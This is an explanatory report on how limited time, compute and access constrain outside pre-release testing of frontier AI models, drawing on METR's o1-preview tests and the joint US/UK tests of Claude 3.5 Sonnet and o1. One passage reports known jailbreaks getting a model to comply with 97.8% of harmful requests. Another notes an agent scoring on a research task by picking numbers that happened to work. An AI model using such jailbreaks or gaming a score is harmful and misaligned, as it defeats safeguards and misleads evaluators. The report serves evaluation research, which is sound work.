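# Time and compute limits on outside testing of frontier AI models before release

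## What outside testers do before a launch, and what limits them

Pre-deployment testing is the testing of an AI model before its release. The companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, do much of it themselves. Several also bring in outside evaluators from government institutes or independent organisations. These evaluators look for dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into computer networks, giving useful help with biological or chemical weapons, and carrying out long technical projects without supervision. The developer usually publishes a summary of their findings in the system card, its safety report on the model.

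Two government bodies do a large share of the outside testing: the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), successor to the US AI Safety Institute. Among the independent groups, METR measures how well models work on their own, Apollo Research looks for deceptive behaviour, and SecureBio covers biology. Many groups can test the same model. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, lists nine groups that tested OpenAI's GPT-5, including METR, which covered sabotage and the automation of AI research, and CAISI and UK AISI, which both covered cyber, biological and chemical capabilities.

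Outside testers do not certify models as safe. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024), UK AISI judged the science too young for certification and described its role as checking companies' claims, advising on safeguards and keeping government informed.

### The steps of a test

A test begins when the developer grants access. The tester gets a key to an API, a programming interface that lets the tester's software send text to the model and collect the replies. The tester also accepts terms on confidentiality and publication, which OpenAI, for example, sets for its third-party testers. The access window is the calendar time from the grant of access to the end of testing. The tester usually works with a checkpoint, a version of the model saved at some point in training, which may differ from the version the public later gets.

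The public version of a model refuses many dangerous requests, and testers learn little about its abilities from a refusal. They therefore ask for a helpful-only model, a version without refusal training. UK AISI also wants to switch safeguards on and off, train the model further, and talk regularly with the developer's evaluation staff. Some testers see the raw chain of thought, the model's unsummarised written reasoning, which helps them tell whether the model refused a task or couldn't do it.

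The tester then connects its harness, the software that runs the tests, records transcripts and scores results. For long tasks, the harness gives the model a scaffold made up of a memory, tools such as a command line, and a loop that returns the result of each action and prompts it for the next. Mundane faults can disrupt this setup. METR (2024), in its elicitation guidelines, lists agent code that cuts off part of the task instructions, limits that end a run too early, and queues for the model that stall an agent in the middle of an interactive job.

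METR calls these spurious failures because they come from the test setup or a fixable quirk, not from a lack of ability. Some quirks are the model's own, such as waiting for confirmation from a human who is not there, or submitting an unchecked answer with most of its budget unused. METR counts faulty reasoning about a difficult technical concept as a "real" failure. Other failures fall in between because fixing them on one task makes the agent worse at another. For example, an agent that checks every step may run out of budget, but one that checks nothing makes more mistakes. METR wants testers to fix every spurious failure, even one that appears in the final run, and to accept real failures after an honest attempt to remove them on practice tasks.

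Testers use the practice tasks for elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability through prompting, tools, repeated attempts or further training. The team runs the model on a development set, reads the transcripts, finds the main causes of failure, changes the prompt or the scaffold, and runs the set again. Under METR's stopping rule, the team can stop only after it has dealt with all spurious failures, and then with either every major type of failure or the five most important. Stopping too soon leads to under-elicitation, where the measured score is lower than the model could reach with more of this work.

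After tuning, the team runs the full suite of tasks it has held back, with repeated attempts at each. Someone then reads the failed runs to find out why they failed, checks the scores for oddities, and writes the report. METR recommends that the team declare it knows of no easy way to improve the result dramatically. When METR published this procedure, it had not yet used it for a full evaluation, and it called its recommendations informed guesses.

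### Four limits

Calendar time is the limit that gets the most attention. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that in one to three weeks testers can often find only obvious vulnerabilities, because they have no time to design new methods, build a scaffold for the model or rerun failed tests. The EU's Code of Practice treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. But longer testing periods occupy the developer's staff, may delay the release, and leave time for the model to change during testing.

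A token budget is the most text a model may read and write in one attempt at a task, counted in tokens, which are short pieces of text, often parts of words. In an example protocol, METR (2024) proposed spending at least twice as much on each attempt as human labour on the task would cost. For a task that takes an engineer eight hours at $100 an hour, that is at least $1,600 per attempt. Ten attempts at each of 50 such tasks would cost at least $800,000.

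The number of attempts decides how much a run of failures can prove. Let *p* be the model's true success rate on a task. The chance that it fails *n* independent attempts in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

Ten failures in ten attempts put an upper bound of about 26% on the model's success rate, so a model that succeeds one time in five could plausibly have failed all ten. A hundred failures in a hundred attempts lower the bound to about 3%. Even a 3% success rate may matter, since a user who tries a hundred times would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The bound also applies only to the setup the tester used, so if a tool was broken, the model might succeed more often with a working one.

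Staff time limits the work between runs. METR designed its protocol for a small team with a few million dollars and about a month, though according to METR's overview, the month assumes the team is already set up and experienced. Finding and fixing failures during the test run can still take a lot of work. Developers' staff time is also scarce, because someone has to answer the testers' questions while preparing a launch.

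Depth of access determines which methods a tester can use. Charnock and colleagues distinguish three levels. With black-box access, a tester can query the model and read its output, sometimes with the chain of thought and with filters off. Grey-box access adds some view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next token, or the ability to fine-tune the model on the tester's own data. White-box access is full access, including to the internal activations and the gradients used in training. Deeper access can partly make up for a short testing period. For instance, token probabilities let a tester estimate a success rate from fewer samples than repeated querying would need. But using deeper access also takes time, so Charnock and colleagues doubt that one kind of access can stand in for another. They also acknowledge developers' worry that fine-tuning and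 internal data could expose trade secrets or ways around the safeguards.

### What more computing power can shorten

Testers can run different tasks, and repeated attempts at the same task, at the same time. So with enough computing power and no cap on queries, the full suite takes little longer than its longest attempt. The steps within an attempt must run in order, because the model has to see the result of one action before it chooses the next.

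Usage caps limit how quickly testers can work. Google told the Future of Life Institute that outside testers of Gemini 2.5 Pro had higher quotas than the public but still faced explicit caps, such as a maximum number of tokens per day. With a hypothetical cap of 200 million tokens a day, a suite of 1,000 attempts using a million tokens each would take five days.

Tuning rounds have to happen one after another, because the team can't know what to repair in the second round until it has read the transcripts of the first. Suppose a tester gets a model on Monday morning and owes a report on Friday evening. Checking and reporting take two days, and each tuning round takes an overnight run and a day of reading. The team connects the harness on Monday and starts a run that night. On Tuesday it reads the transcripts, makes repairs and starts a second overnight run, which it reads on Wednesday. The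 full suite has to run on Wednesday night so that checking can start on Thursday. The team would have time for two rounds of tuning, or three if the model had arrived on Sunday evening and the harness had worked at once.

Ten times the computing power would not add a round to this schedule, because the runs already happen overnight. More readers could help, but they would still have to agree on a repair before the next run, which limits the gain. A longer window increases the number of rounds more than proportionally, because connecting, checking and reporting take three days regardless of its length. Ten working days would allow seven rounds.

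### Errors in both directions

Developers tie release decisions to capability thresholds, so a missed capability can change the decision. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) compares the model with the company's Critical Capability Levels, the points at which a model without safeguards could raise the risk of severe harm. Google found that the model had reached none of them and therefore deemed it acceptable to deploy. Outside testers' findings informed this judgement. Google adds a safety margin and treats a model as having reached a level if it cannot rule that out, but the margin helps only if it is at least as large as the ability the tests missed.

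A measure from METR shows how large that can be. Its time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. The METR protocol of 2024 used an earlier version that can be calculated by hand. It groups tasks into levels, each covering tasks four times as long as the last, so level 0 runs from one to four minutes and level 3 from about one to four hours. The success rates at all levels add up to a number *L*, and the horizon is 4^*L* minutes. One of METR's example models succeeds at rates of 1, 0.94, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1 on levels 0 to 4, which gives an *L* of 3.34 and a horizon of about 1.7 hours. If spurious failures lowered the 0.5 to 0.1 and the 0.1 to zero, *L* would drop by 0.5 and the horizon would halve to about 51 minutes. METR's very conservative bound at the time was one hour, below which it thought a substantial risk of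 catastrophe unlikely. The tester would therefore have wrongly placed the model below the bound, and could make the same error with a higher bound and a stronger model.

Too little testing can also make a model look more capable than it is. A model with a true success rate of 10% has a 27% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts, and a tester who stops after those three will then report a rate of a third or more. METR warns that a model may succeed on very hard tasks through a lucky guess or because it has memorised a published solution. Testers need time to check for this in the transcripts. A rushed team may also not have time to prepare separate tasks for tuning and scoring. UK AISI keeps the two sets apart because tuning a prompt on the test questions inflates the score.

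### What the public can find out

Published accounts often omit when access began and ended. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the blogger miclchen collected the publicly available durations, using research by Anthropic's model Claude, and cautioned that many models had outside tests of undisclosed length. The list is best used to find system cards and testers' reports, because it credits Stein and colleagues with a sentence about testing time that comes from a footnote by Charnock and colleagues.

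Exact start and end dates do not show how much working time testers had. A window that opens on a Friday evening and closes eight days later contains five working days, and testers may spend some of those waiting for a replacement checkpoint or a repaired connection. Access before launch may also lead to testing after it. OpenAI gave CAISI early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that acts on a user's behalf. The CAISI team used that access to learn how the system was built, and later attacked the released version to look for security flaws.

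Google disclosed what kind of access outside testers had to Gemini 1.5 Pro, but not exactly how long they had it. Its technical report described black-box access to a February 2024 checkpoint, through a chat window and an API, with the option of turning the safety filters off. The access lasted "a number of weeks", and the entry in miclchen's list contains only that phrase. On the schedule above, two weeks would leave room for seven tuning rounds, and eight weeks for 37.

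In April, Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, a short summary of the model's safety. A spokesperson mentioned "assurance evaluations" before release but named no outside tester in the quoted statement. Google later told the Future of Life Institute that the longest continuous access any outside tester had to the model was more than three weeks and at most five. OpenAI's answer for GPT-5 was more than two weeks and at most three, and xAI's for Grok 4 was more than five weeks. These answers give only the longest access, not how long other testers had. Neither Google nor xAI named its testers.

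In November 2025, Google's general account of outside testing of Gemini 3 Pro again referred only to "specialist independent groups" and gave no dates or budgets. Google did disclose that these groups had tested a similar earlier version, and that its own evaluations had found no material change in capability between that version and the final one. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google involves external parties "where required or appropriate", which leaves much of this to its own discretion.

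Google's latest report, the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026), is far longer, at 217 pages according to the blogger thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*. It has sections on elicitation, independent external testing in general, and outside tests for weapons-related risks, cybersecurity and manipulation. Thezvi quotes Google's main finding that it could not rule out that the model, without safeguards, was approaching its thresholds for cyberattacks and biological risks. Google first released Argon only to a vetted group of cybersecurity experts and voluntarily gave the US government early access, according to an AFP report in The Standard, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*. The government had by then set up a voluntary process for vetting the most powerful models before release.

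## METR's tests of o1-preview in September 2024

OpenAI's first reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, were o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini. METR got access to o1-mini on 28 August 2024 and to o1-preview on 3 September, and ended its testing on 9 September. OpenAI released both models on 12 September. METR's list of published tests, *Evaluation reports*, gives the same date for METR's report.

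METR first got access to o1-mini twelve days before testing ended, and to o1-preview, the stronger model, six days before. A commenter in the LessWrong thread *OpenAI o1* wrote on launch day that METR had had only about ten days, which fits neither model. Leaving out weekends and Labor Day, METR had eight working days with o1-mini and five with o1-preview, counting the first and last day of each window. On the schedule sketched earlier, five working days allow two rounds of tuning. The early access to o1-mini could have added to that, but only for faults that the two models shared.

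### The two sets of tasks

METR ran the models on its autonomy suite, which then had 77 tasks. The tasks cover cyberattacks, AI research, general software engineering and the skills a model would need to copy itself and keep itself running. To solve them, an agent has to work at a command line, look at the results and try again. An earlier version of the suite had 86 tasks, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), and on that version METR had found no significant gain from GPT-4 to GPT-4o.

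METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025), which reused 76 of the 77 tasks after METR dropped one for a scoring error, gives the fullest account of the suite. The tasks took skilled people between five minutes and eight hours each. METR hired experts to set these times and gave them the same virtual machine as the model, plus a web browser but no help from language models. METR kept most of the tasks private so they would not end up in training data, and it tuned its scaffolds on a separate development set of seven task families.

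METR made every task easier than the real crime or research project behind it, so a model that fails them is probably not dangerous on its own, though one that passes them all may still be harmless. The reason to run the suite before a release is that failure can be evidence of safety, but only if the model failed because it lacked the ability, and not because, for example, its scaffold garbled a command.

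The second set consisted of seven AI research tasks, an early form of the suite METR later published as RE-Bench. Each gives the agent a working but mediocre piece of machine-learning code to improve. One task, which METR's founder Beth Barnes described in her talk *METR Updates & Research Directions*, is to build a masked language model (one that learns to fill in missing words) without using division or exponentiation, so that the agent can't copy a standard tutorial. METR scales the scores so that the starting code gets 0 and an expert's reference solution, which took far more than eight hours to produce, gets 1. Human experts averaged 0.64 after eight hours. METR later excluded one of the seven tasks from its tests of models because an agent could do well on it by picking numbers that happened to work.

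### Repairing the scaffold

During the window, METR changed the scaffold around the models without retraining them, and the agents' performance rose substantially within a few days of staff work. METR gave three reasons why it "could not confidently upper-bound the capabilities of the models" in the time it had: the models' reasoning and planning looked strong in the transcripts, a little work on the scaffold had produced large gains, and many of the remaining failures still looked fixable.

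Reasoning models can cause problems in a scaffold that older models do not. METR's *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025) describes several examples from a test six months later on a version of the same suite. The model sometimes returned no command, or several at once, and sometimes invented the output of a tool it had never called. METR told it to write its commands as marked blocks of code, ran only the first block in each reply and discarded the rest. It also removed the model's earlier chains of thought from the history that the scaffold sent back at each step, because they were long and cluttered the prompt. In less than a week, these changes noticeably improved the model's score on the development tasks.

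Triframe, the scaffold in that test, also shows how much a loop can improve a model's performance. At each step the model writes a plan, then three commands based on the plan and three that are not. It rates each command twice on a scale from −2 to 2, and the scaffold runs the one with the highest average. METR's simpler scaffold worked well for most frontier models but was not enough for DeepSeek-V3, a chat model from the same company. Switching to Triframe raised DeepSeek-V3's performance significantly. However, each action takes several calls to the model, which uses up a token budget faster.

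### Sorting the failures

METR's third reason, the rate of fixable failures, depends on how a reader of transcripts classifies the failures. In its test of an early checkpoint of o1, the full model that followed o1-preview, METR judged about 70% of the failures it observed to be spurious. A METR researcher later cautioned that the organisation uses "spurious" broadly. He estimated that in experiments with earlier models, a small amount of effort had fixed only about half of such problems.

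The size of the hidden margin varies a great deal with these judgements. Let *s* be the measured success rate, *f* the share of failures that a tester calls spurious, *g* the share of those that someone can in fact repair, and *r* the chance that a repaired run succeeds. The corrected rate is

*s* + (1 − *s*) × *f* × *g* × *r*

If a hypothetical agent succeeds in 40% of its runs, then with *f* at 0.7, *g* at 0.5 and an assumed *r* of 0.5, its corrected rate is about 50%. METR's elicitation guidelines also let a tester count each spurious failure as a success. This sets *g* and *r* to 1 and gives 82% from the same transcripts, about double the original rate. METR warned that this procedure may overestimate a model's abilities if testers wrongly treat some failures as spurious.

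A later sample gives an idea of what the failures were. For METR's paper on the time horizon, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) read 32 failed runs by o1 and 31 by a GPT-4 model from November 2023, and assigned each a main cause.

| Cause of failure | GPT-4 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gave up too early | 8 | 16 |
| Repeated an action that had failed | 12 | 2 |
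| Wrong mental arithmetic or reasoning | 6 | 7 |
| Poor plan or choice of tool | 4 | 6 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |

Half of o1's failures came from giving up. METR's guidelines count quitting with plenty of budget left as a spurious failure, because a reminder in the prompt or a little training might fix it. Dropping one approach too soon is harder to classify, because the same reminder could make the agent persist with a bad approach on another task. With only 32 runs, the true share of failures from giving up could be from about a third to two thirds. The o1 failures also came from harder tasks than GPT-4's, because o1 had solved more of the easy ones, so the two columns do not compare failures on the same tasks.

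### Does a fast gain mean that more is to come?

In the September test, a few days of work raised the scores a lot. If a better scaffold raises the score on held-out tasks by more than chance would explain, the old score was an underestimate. But the conclusion that a few more weeks would have raised the scores further, and that the published score was therefore too low, is only justified if there were still problems left to fix.

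METR noted that many failures still looked fixable after its changes. That is the main reason to think further work would have raised the score, and the size of the gain is only weak evidence for it. Suppose an agent solves 20% of its tasks on Monday and 40% on Friday. The whole gain may have come from a repair on Tuesday that stopped the scaffold from cutting off long commands, with no later change helping. Or each night's run may have added a few points from a different repair, including the last one, in which case a tester would expect more work on Saturday to help. To tell these cases apart, a reader needs the score after every round, or at least an honest list of what was still going wrong at the end.

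The case for a large hidden margin would be weaker if the last rounds had brought no gains, if the gains on the development tasks had vanished on the held-out ones, or if most of the remaining failures had been errors of reasoning. METR had some cause to worry that gains would not carry over to held-out tasks, because in its DeepSeek tests it found that tuning on the autonomy tasks carried over poorly to the AI research tasks. The most direct check is the one METR proposed in its March 2024 protocol, which asks whether another team could rapidly and predictably improve the result. If a second team tried for a month and made no progress, that would be strong evidence that the first had left little room for improvement.

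Tuning can also produce apparent gains by luck. A team that tries five versions of a scaffold on a few tasks and keeps the best will tend to pick one that scored well partly by chance. METR guarded against this by scoring on tasks it had not used for tuning, but this works less well if testers keep changing the scaffold after seeing the held-out results.

In its DeepSeek-V3 report, METR described the model as "clearly sensitive to elicitation" and thought a better scaffold might bring out more ability, since it had spent less time on this model than on others. Yet it also speculated that significantly more effort, even further training for agent work, would not change its results much. METR may have meant that a moderate improvement would not change how the model compared with others. Either way, it did not treat a fast early gain as proof that a large gain would follow.

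Some readers of OpenAI's system card in 2024 also worried about under-elicitation, for a different reason. One commenter in the LessWrong thread noted that o1-preview had improved greatly on science questions and competitive programming but hardly at all on tests of autonomous research, and suspected that the autonomy tests were missing something. DeepSeek-R1 showed a similar pattern. It beat DeepSeek-V3 by 30 and 38 percentage points on two programming benchmarks, LiveCodeBench and Codeforces. METR found it striking that R1's time horizon was nevertheless barely longer, at slightly over 35 minutes against slightly under 33. R1 also gained only 7 points on SWE-bench Verified, a test built from real software repairs, so the small gain was not limited to METR's tasks. A wide gap between exam questions and agent work can be a real feature of a model, or it can mean that nobody has yet trained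 the model to act as an agent. METR thought such training might raise R1's abilities significantly.

METR said only that it could not set an upper bound on o1-preview's capabilities, a narrower claim than the one its readers drew from it. Further work might still have hardly changed the score. A single successful run proves that a model can do a task, but failed runs don't prove that it can't, because nobody can try every prompt. METR repeated in its 2025 reports that no test can prove that there is no better way to elicit a model's capabilities, though a longer testing period can make large omissions less likely.

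### The later measurements

After the release, other people's scaffolds substantially improved o1-preview's coding, according to the METR researcher who explained how METR classifies failures. He gave the example of AIDE, agent software that searches through many versions of a program, though he had seen nothing groundbreaking. These gains support METR's caution in September, since releasing a model lets anyone build such software for it.

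In March 2025, METR estimated o1-preview's 50% horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model can complete half the time. o1-preview did slightly worse than DeepSeek-R1, so its horizon was at or just under 35 minutes, well below that of the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. None of the models compared could complete tasks longer than 20 minutes 80% of the time. The full o1 did better than o1-preview, as expected. On the AI research tasks, o1 with a budget of one hour did about as well as DeepSeek-V3 with sixteen hours.

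These figures can't show how much METR missed in September, because METR changed more than the tuning. Between its February and March reports, it removed eight tasks, switched from measured human times to estimates for the research tasks, and replaced a single pass mark of 0.8 with a separate mark for each task. As a result, DeepSeek-V3's horizon moved from slightly over 30 minutes to slightly under 33, though the model was the same. Token budgets also differed between models. METR allowed 2 million tokens per run for DeepSeek-V3 and 8 million for R1. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* notes that METR later used a slightly modified scaffold for o1 and o1-preview in its time-horizon work. According to METR (2026), the suite then grew again, from 170 to 228 tasks, and the number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. A clean test would compare the September scaffold with a later one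 on the same tasks with the same pass marks.

o1-preview's horizon would have had to be about 1.7 times the later estimate to reach METR's one-hour bound of 2024. The comparison is rough because that bound rests on the older way of calculating the horizon. The gap is smaller than the halving in the worked example above. Kwa and colleagues put wide error bars on each model's horizon and trusted the trend across models more. By their measure, o3, which OpenAI released seven months after o1-preview, had a horizon of about 110 minutes.

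## The joint US–UK government tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

In November and December 2024, two to three months after METR tested o1-preview, the US and UK institutes reported on two models they had tested together before release. One was an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October under the same name as its June predecessor. This report calls the two versions October Sonnet and June Sonnet. The other model was o1, which OpenAI released on 5 December.

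The institutes published their attempt limits, task lists and many of their mistakes, but not how many days of access they had. US AISI and UK AISI mention only "a limited period of access" to the October Sonnet, and US AISI and UK AISI (2024) use the same words for o1. Neither report gives a start or end date, whereas METR had published both for o1-preview. The Claude report gives the model's release date as 10 October in one place and 22 October in another.

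The order of work gives a rough idea of what fitted into each testing window. For the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, staff tuned prompts and environments on development tasks, then ran the full suite. For o1, problems remained after the full run, so staff returned to the development tasks, made more repairs and ran everything again. UK AISI's planning figures from that autumn allowed one to two weeks for light automated testing (including checks and reporting), one to two weeks for tests with some manual work, and several weeks for the most intensive tests. UK AISI called these tiers a work in progress, and no evidence links either exercise to a particular tier.

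The institutes gave the developers their initial findings before release, but published the Claude results 28 days after launch and the o1 results 13 days after launch. OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024) mentions that the institutes tested "a version" of the model but leaves out their findings.

### What each institute ran

US AISI relied on public benchmarks. Cybench consists of 40 hacking challenges from professional-level competitions, in which the agent must find a hidden string. In MLAgentBench, an agent tries to improve a machine-learning model, and LAB-Bench consists of multiple-choice questions about practical biology. UK AISI wrote or commissioned 32 of its 47 hacking tasks and kept them private. Its experts graded each task by the skill it requires, from technical non-expert and apprentice (one to three years in the profession) up to a well-resourced nation state. For software and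 general reasoning, UK AISI used 14 task families, just over half of them adapted from METR's.

| Tests | October Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| US AISI, hacking | 40 tasks, 10 attempts each, 100 messages | The same |
| UK AISI, hacking | 47 tasks, 10 attempts each, no published cap | The same |
| US AISI, machine learning | 9 tasks, 5 attempts each, 60 messages | 9 tasks, 10 attempts each, 100 messages or 120 minutes of tool time |
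| UK AISI, software and reasoning | 14 families, mostly 10 attempts per task, no published cap | The same, with some changes of task |
| US AISI, biology | 1,166 questions | 1,166 questions, 33 of them also put 20 times |
| Both, safeguards | Known jailbreaks on harmful requests | Not tested |

In US AISI's hacking tests, each message contained one tool call, so the 100-message cap limited the number of steps. Neither institute published a token budget for a whole attempt. In the Claude exercise, models could write at least 4,096 tokens per message, which was nearly always enough to finish an answer or an action. Under the same message cap, a model that reasons at length before each step, as o1 does, can do more reasoning in total than one that doesn't.

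Both institutes ran their agents in the same simple loop. Hacking agents had a command line, Python, file-editing tools and Ghidra, a program for reverse-engineering compiled software. In biology, US AISI supplied Python and sequence-analysis packages for the two question sets where the human experts had also used tools. The institutes gave different amounts of help in the prompt. UK AISI often told its hacking agents little more than where the flag was, while US AISI expanded the MLAgentBench instructions so that agents would waste fewer steps working out the task.

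In both exercises, the institutes spent significantly less on each task than it would have cost to pay a human to do it. METR's example protocol from the same year proposed spending at least twice the human cost. The institutes acknowledged that their results might therefore understate what the models could do with more time, more attempts or a better agent.

### Results against the comparison models

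The institutes ran the same tests on models that were already public. US AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* summarise the main scores. The hacking score is the share of tasks that the model solved at least once in ten attempts. The other scores are averages over attempts.

| Test | October Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
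|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK hacking, non-expert | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| UK hacking, apprentice | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| MLAgentBench | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| UK software engineering | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| UK general reasoning | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

On the MLAgentBench scale, 0% is the unimproved model and 100% the best human result.

Many of these gaps are differences of only one or two tasks. The October Sonnet solved 13 Cybench tasks, and the best comparison model solved 14. On the apprentice tasks, the scores of 36% and 29% correspond to five and four tasks out of 14. o1's apprentice score is uncertain because the report gives 46% in one place and 36% in another, and 36% does not match any whole number of the 13 tasks it counts there.

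o1's clearest lead was on Cybench. It solved every task that any comparison model solved, plus three in cryptography that none of them did. It solved one of the three in all ten attempts, another in three and the last in only one. A model with a true success rate of 10% on a task will fail ten attempts in a row about 35% of the time, and five in a row about 59% of the time. With half the attempts, US AISI would probably have missed that last task.

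The o1 checkpoint had faults in calling tools and formatting its output. The institutes adjusted their prompts and added simple ways to recover from errors, but thought a version better optimised for tool use might score higher on many tests. In Bugged Tools, a task family in which the agent works with external tools that may be faulty, o1 succeeded in 24% of attempts, compared with 73% for o1-preview and 72% for the October Sonnet. The tool-calling fault is a likely explanation, but UK AISI did not say why o1 did so badly. Without Bugged Tools, o1 trails the October Sonnet in software engineering by about 12 points instead of 17.

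In biology, the October Sonnet did slightly better than human experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences when it had tools, and significantly worse on three of the other four question sets. o1 appeared weaker than the experts on every set except the table questions. But when US AISI put each of the 33 cloning questions to o1 20 times and took the most frequent answer, o1 matched the experts. US AISI did not repeat this on the 600 sequence questions because of the cost, so its compute budget limited what it could learn there, regardless of how long it had for testing.

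In the safeguard tests, known attacks worked on the October Sonnet with little or no modification. One attack, which UK AISI had tuned on the June Sonnet, got the October Sonnet to comply with 97.8% of the harmful requests in one public set within five tries. The attack hardly affected the model's accuracy on difficult science questions, which went from 60.6% to 60.1%.

### Were the caps binding?

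A message cap is binding if it ends attempts that would have succeeded with more messages. The number of attempts that reached the cap doesn't show whether it was binding for Cybench, because an attempt counted as a failure only after using all 100 messages. It is more useful to look at how many messages the successful attempts took.

Halving the October Sonnet's cap of 100 messages per attempt would have lowered its success rate by less than 1%. If that means one percentage point, fewer than four of the model's 106 successes came after message 50. From this result, US AISI inferred that raising the cap above 100 would have a modest effect. A higher cap would probably help more if the success rate were still rising steadily, for example from 20% at message 25 to 25% at message 50 and 30% at message 100.

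o1 behaved differently. It was no quicker than the most efficient comparison model on challenges that took few messages, but it went on solving more of them after the others had levelled off. US AISI did not publish how much o1 would have lost at 50 messages. It had kept the cap at 100, where the October Sonnet gained almost nothing from the last 50 messages, so the limit may have been loose for Claude and binding for o1.

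A message cap can lower a model's score even when its success curve is flat. A task that needs at least 150 messages will still be unsolved at 50 and at 100, so it does not make the curve rise. No model in either exercise solved any of the 16 Cybench tasks that had taken the fastest human team more than 75 minutes. These tasks may have been too hard for the models, or they may just have needed more messages than the cap allowed.

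Rerunning the failed tasks with a higher step limit would directly test whether the limit caused the failures. UK AISI instead took three of its own tasks that the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had failed, and had a tester give hints or step in when the model got stuck, to find out how much help it needed. On one apprentice-level task, the model failed to write a working exploit even when given the correct strategy and skeleton code. On another, it made a correct plan but couldn't carry it out. On the hardest, it found two of three weaknesses and could not exploit the third. The model probably failed these tasks because it lacked the skill, not because it ran out of steps.

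It is harder to tell from the MLAgentBench data whether the message cap limited the agents. In the Claude exercise, agents could not submit before message 20 and had to stop at 60, and an agent that submitted nothing scored zero. The models used between 37 and 40 messages on average. If every count lies between 20 and 60, a mean of 40 is consistent with up to half of the attempts ending at 60. A cluster of attempts at 60, especially one with many zero scores, would indicate that the cap limited the agents. US AISI published only smoothed curves of the counts, which would blur such a cluster, and did not give the share of attempts that ran out of messages.

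For o1, US AISI raised the message limit to 100 and limited total tool running time to 120 minutes. It also retested the older models under these rules. On the eight tasks listed in both score tables, average scores fell for all three models that appear in both reports, from 58% to 49% for the October Sonnet, from 44% to 30% for the June Sonnet, and from 31% to 24% for GPT-4o. In the first exercise, these models had used an average of 73, 89 and 59 minutes of tool time respectively, so the models that had used more tool time lost more points. Some of the earlier attempts had probably run for more than two hours, and the new time limit would have cut those short.

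That explanation is tentative because the scores have standard errors of several points, the sample is only three models, and US AISI had also changed the rules for submitting. Still, the comparison is a reason not to judge a budget by only one of its limits. An agent with 40 more messages may be able to do less work if each experiment draws on a fixed time allowance.

### Caveats about time and about method

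The institutes attributed some of the gaps in their results to the short testing window. They expected users to discover techniques that would improve both models' performance, and thought a longer period would support more robust conclusions. In the strongest of these caveats, UK AISI said it could not assess the ceiling of o1's capabilities given "the time constraints and limitations of this testing exercise", and it thought more elicitation and manual probing would have been informative. METR had reached a similar conclusion about o1-preview.

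After the full run of its hacking tests on Claude, UK AISI fixed timeouts in the Python tool and a mistake in how the agent received the name of its target. Scores rose, and UK AISI took this as a sign that further improvements might be possible. In its software tests of the October Sonnet, staff did not run some tasks the intended number of times and may have recorded some technical faults as failures of the agent. More time for checking could have caught these errors.

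Other weaknesses came from the design of the tests, and a few more days with the model would not have removed them:

- UK AISI tried only one type of agent for hacking, without specialising it for either model.
- Most of its hacking tasks were at non-expert or apprentice level. In the o1 exercise, only two reached expert level and none required the skills of a nation state.
- US AISI's biology questions tested practical research tasks, not knowledge of biological weapons.
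- Models may have seen public tasks in training. The October Sonnet did slightly worse on UK AISI's private tasks, which could be a sign of this, but the sample was too small to tell.
- The error bars reflect the choice of tasks. They don't show how much a different agent would have changed the scores.

The institutes could work on most of these problems before a model arrived, by writing harder tasks and preparing several agents. They could patch around the faulty tool calls in the o1 checkpoint, but only OpenAI could supply a better checkpoint.

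### Shallow access and the purpose of the tests

Before the joint exercises, when Anthropic released the June Sonnet, a forum post titled *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* questioned how much access UK AISI had received for its earlier test of that model. The post inferred that the institute had received only the shallowest access, because Anthropic's model card described methods for getting answers without refusals as internal. It contrasted this with Google DeepMind, which had let outside groups turn its safety filters down or off. The post argued that an evaluator with shallow access could easily fail to elicit a dangerous capability that users with much more time and later techniques might elicit.

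The joint reports partly address the point about depth. US AISI used a non-public helpful-only version of the October Sonnet to grade the answers that jailbreaks produced, though it did not report running the capability tests on that version. The o1 checkpoint did not have all the safeguards planned for release. The jailbreaks' success also suggests that refusals did little to stop testers from measuring ability, at least on the October Sonnet. But neither report mentions fine-tuning, which UK AISI listed among the ways to bring out a model's abilities.

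The argument about time is stronger, and the institutes conceded it in their reports. Released models stay available for months, and thousands of users can try prompts and scaffolds that the two teams had no time to test. A low score from a short test is therefore weak evidence of what users will eventually achieve.

UK AISI had already declined to certify models as safe, and both reports include a disclaimer that the results do not indicate whether a system is safe or appropriate for release. UK AISI's *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year* describes the tests as a basis for governments to decide whether and when to intervene. In February 2024, the British technology trade association techUK (2024) described the institute's evaluations as early warnings. It said the institute was not a regulator and that developers made the release decisions.

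Tests can give a useful early warning without measuring a model's full ability, if they are sensitive enough to detect a large jump. Cybench detected o1's lead in cryptography. But a government that wants to know how much stronger a determined user could make a model needs an estimate of its maximum ability, which UK AISI could not give for o1. UK AISI also withheld its biology findings in both exercises, so the public saw only part of the warning.

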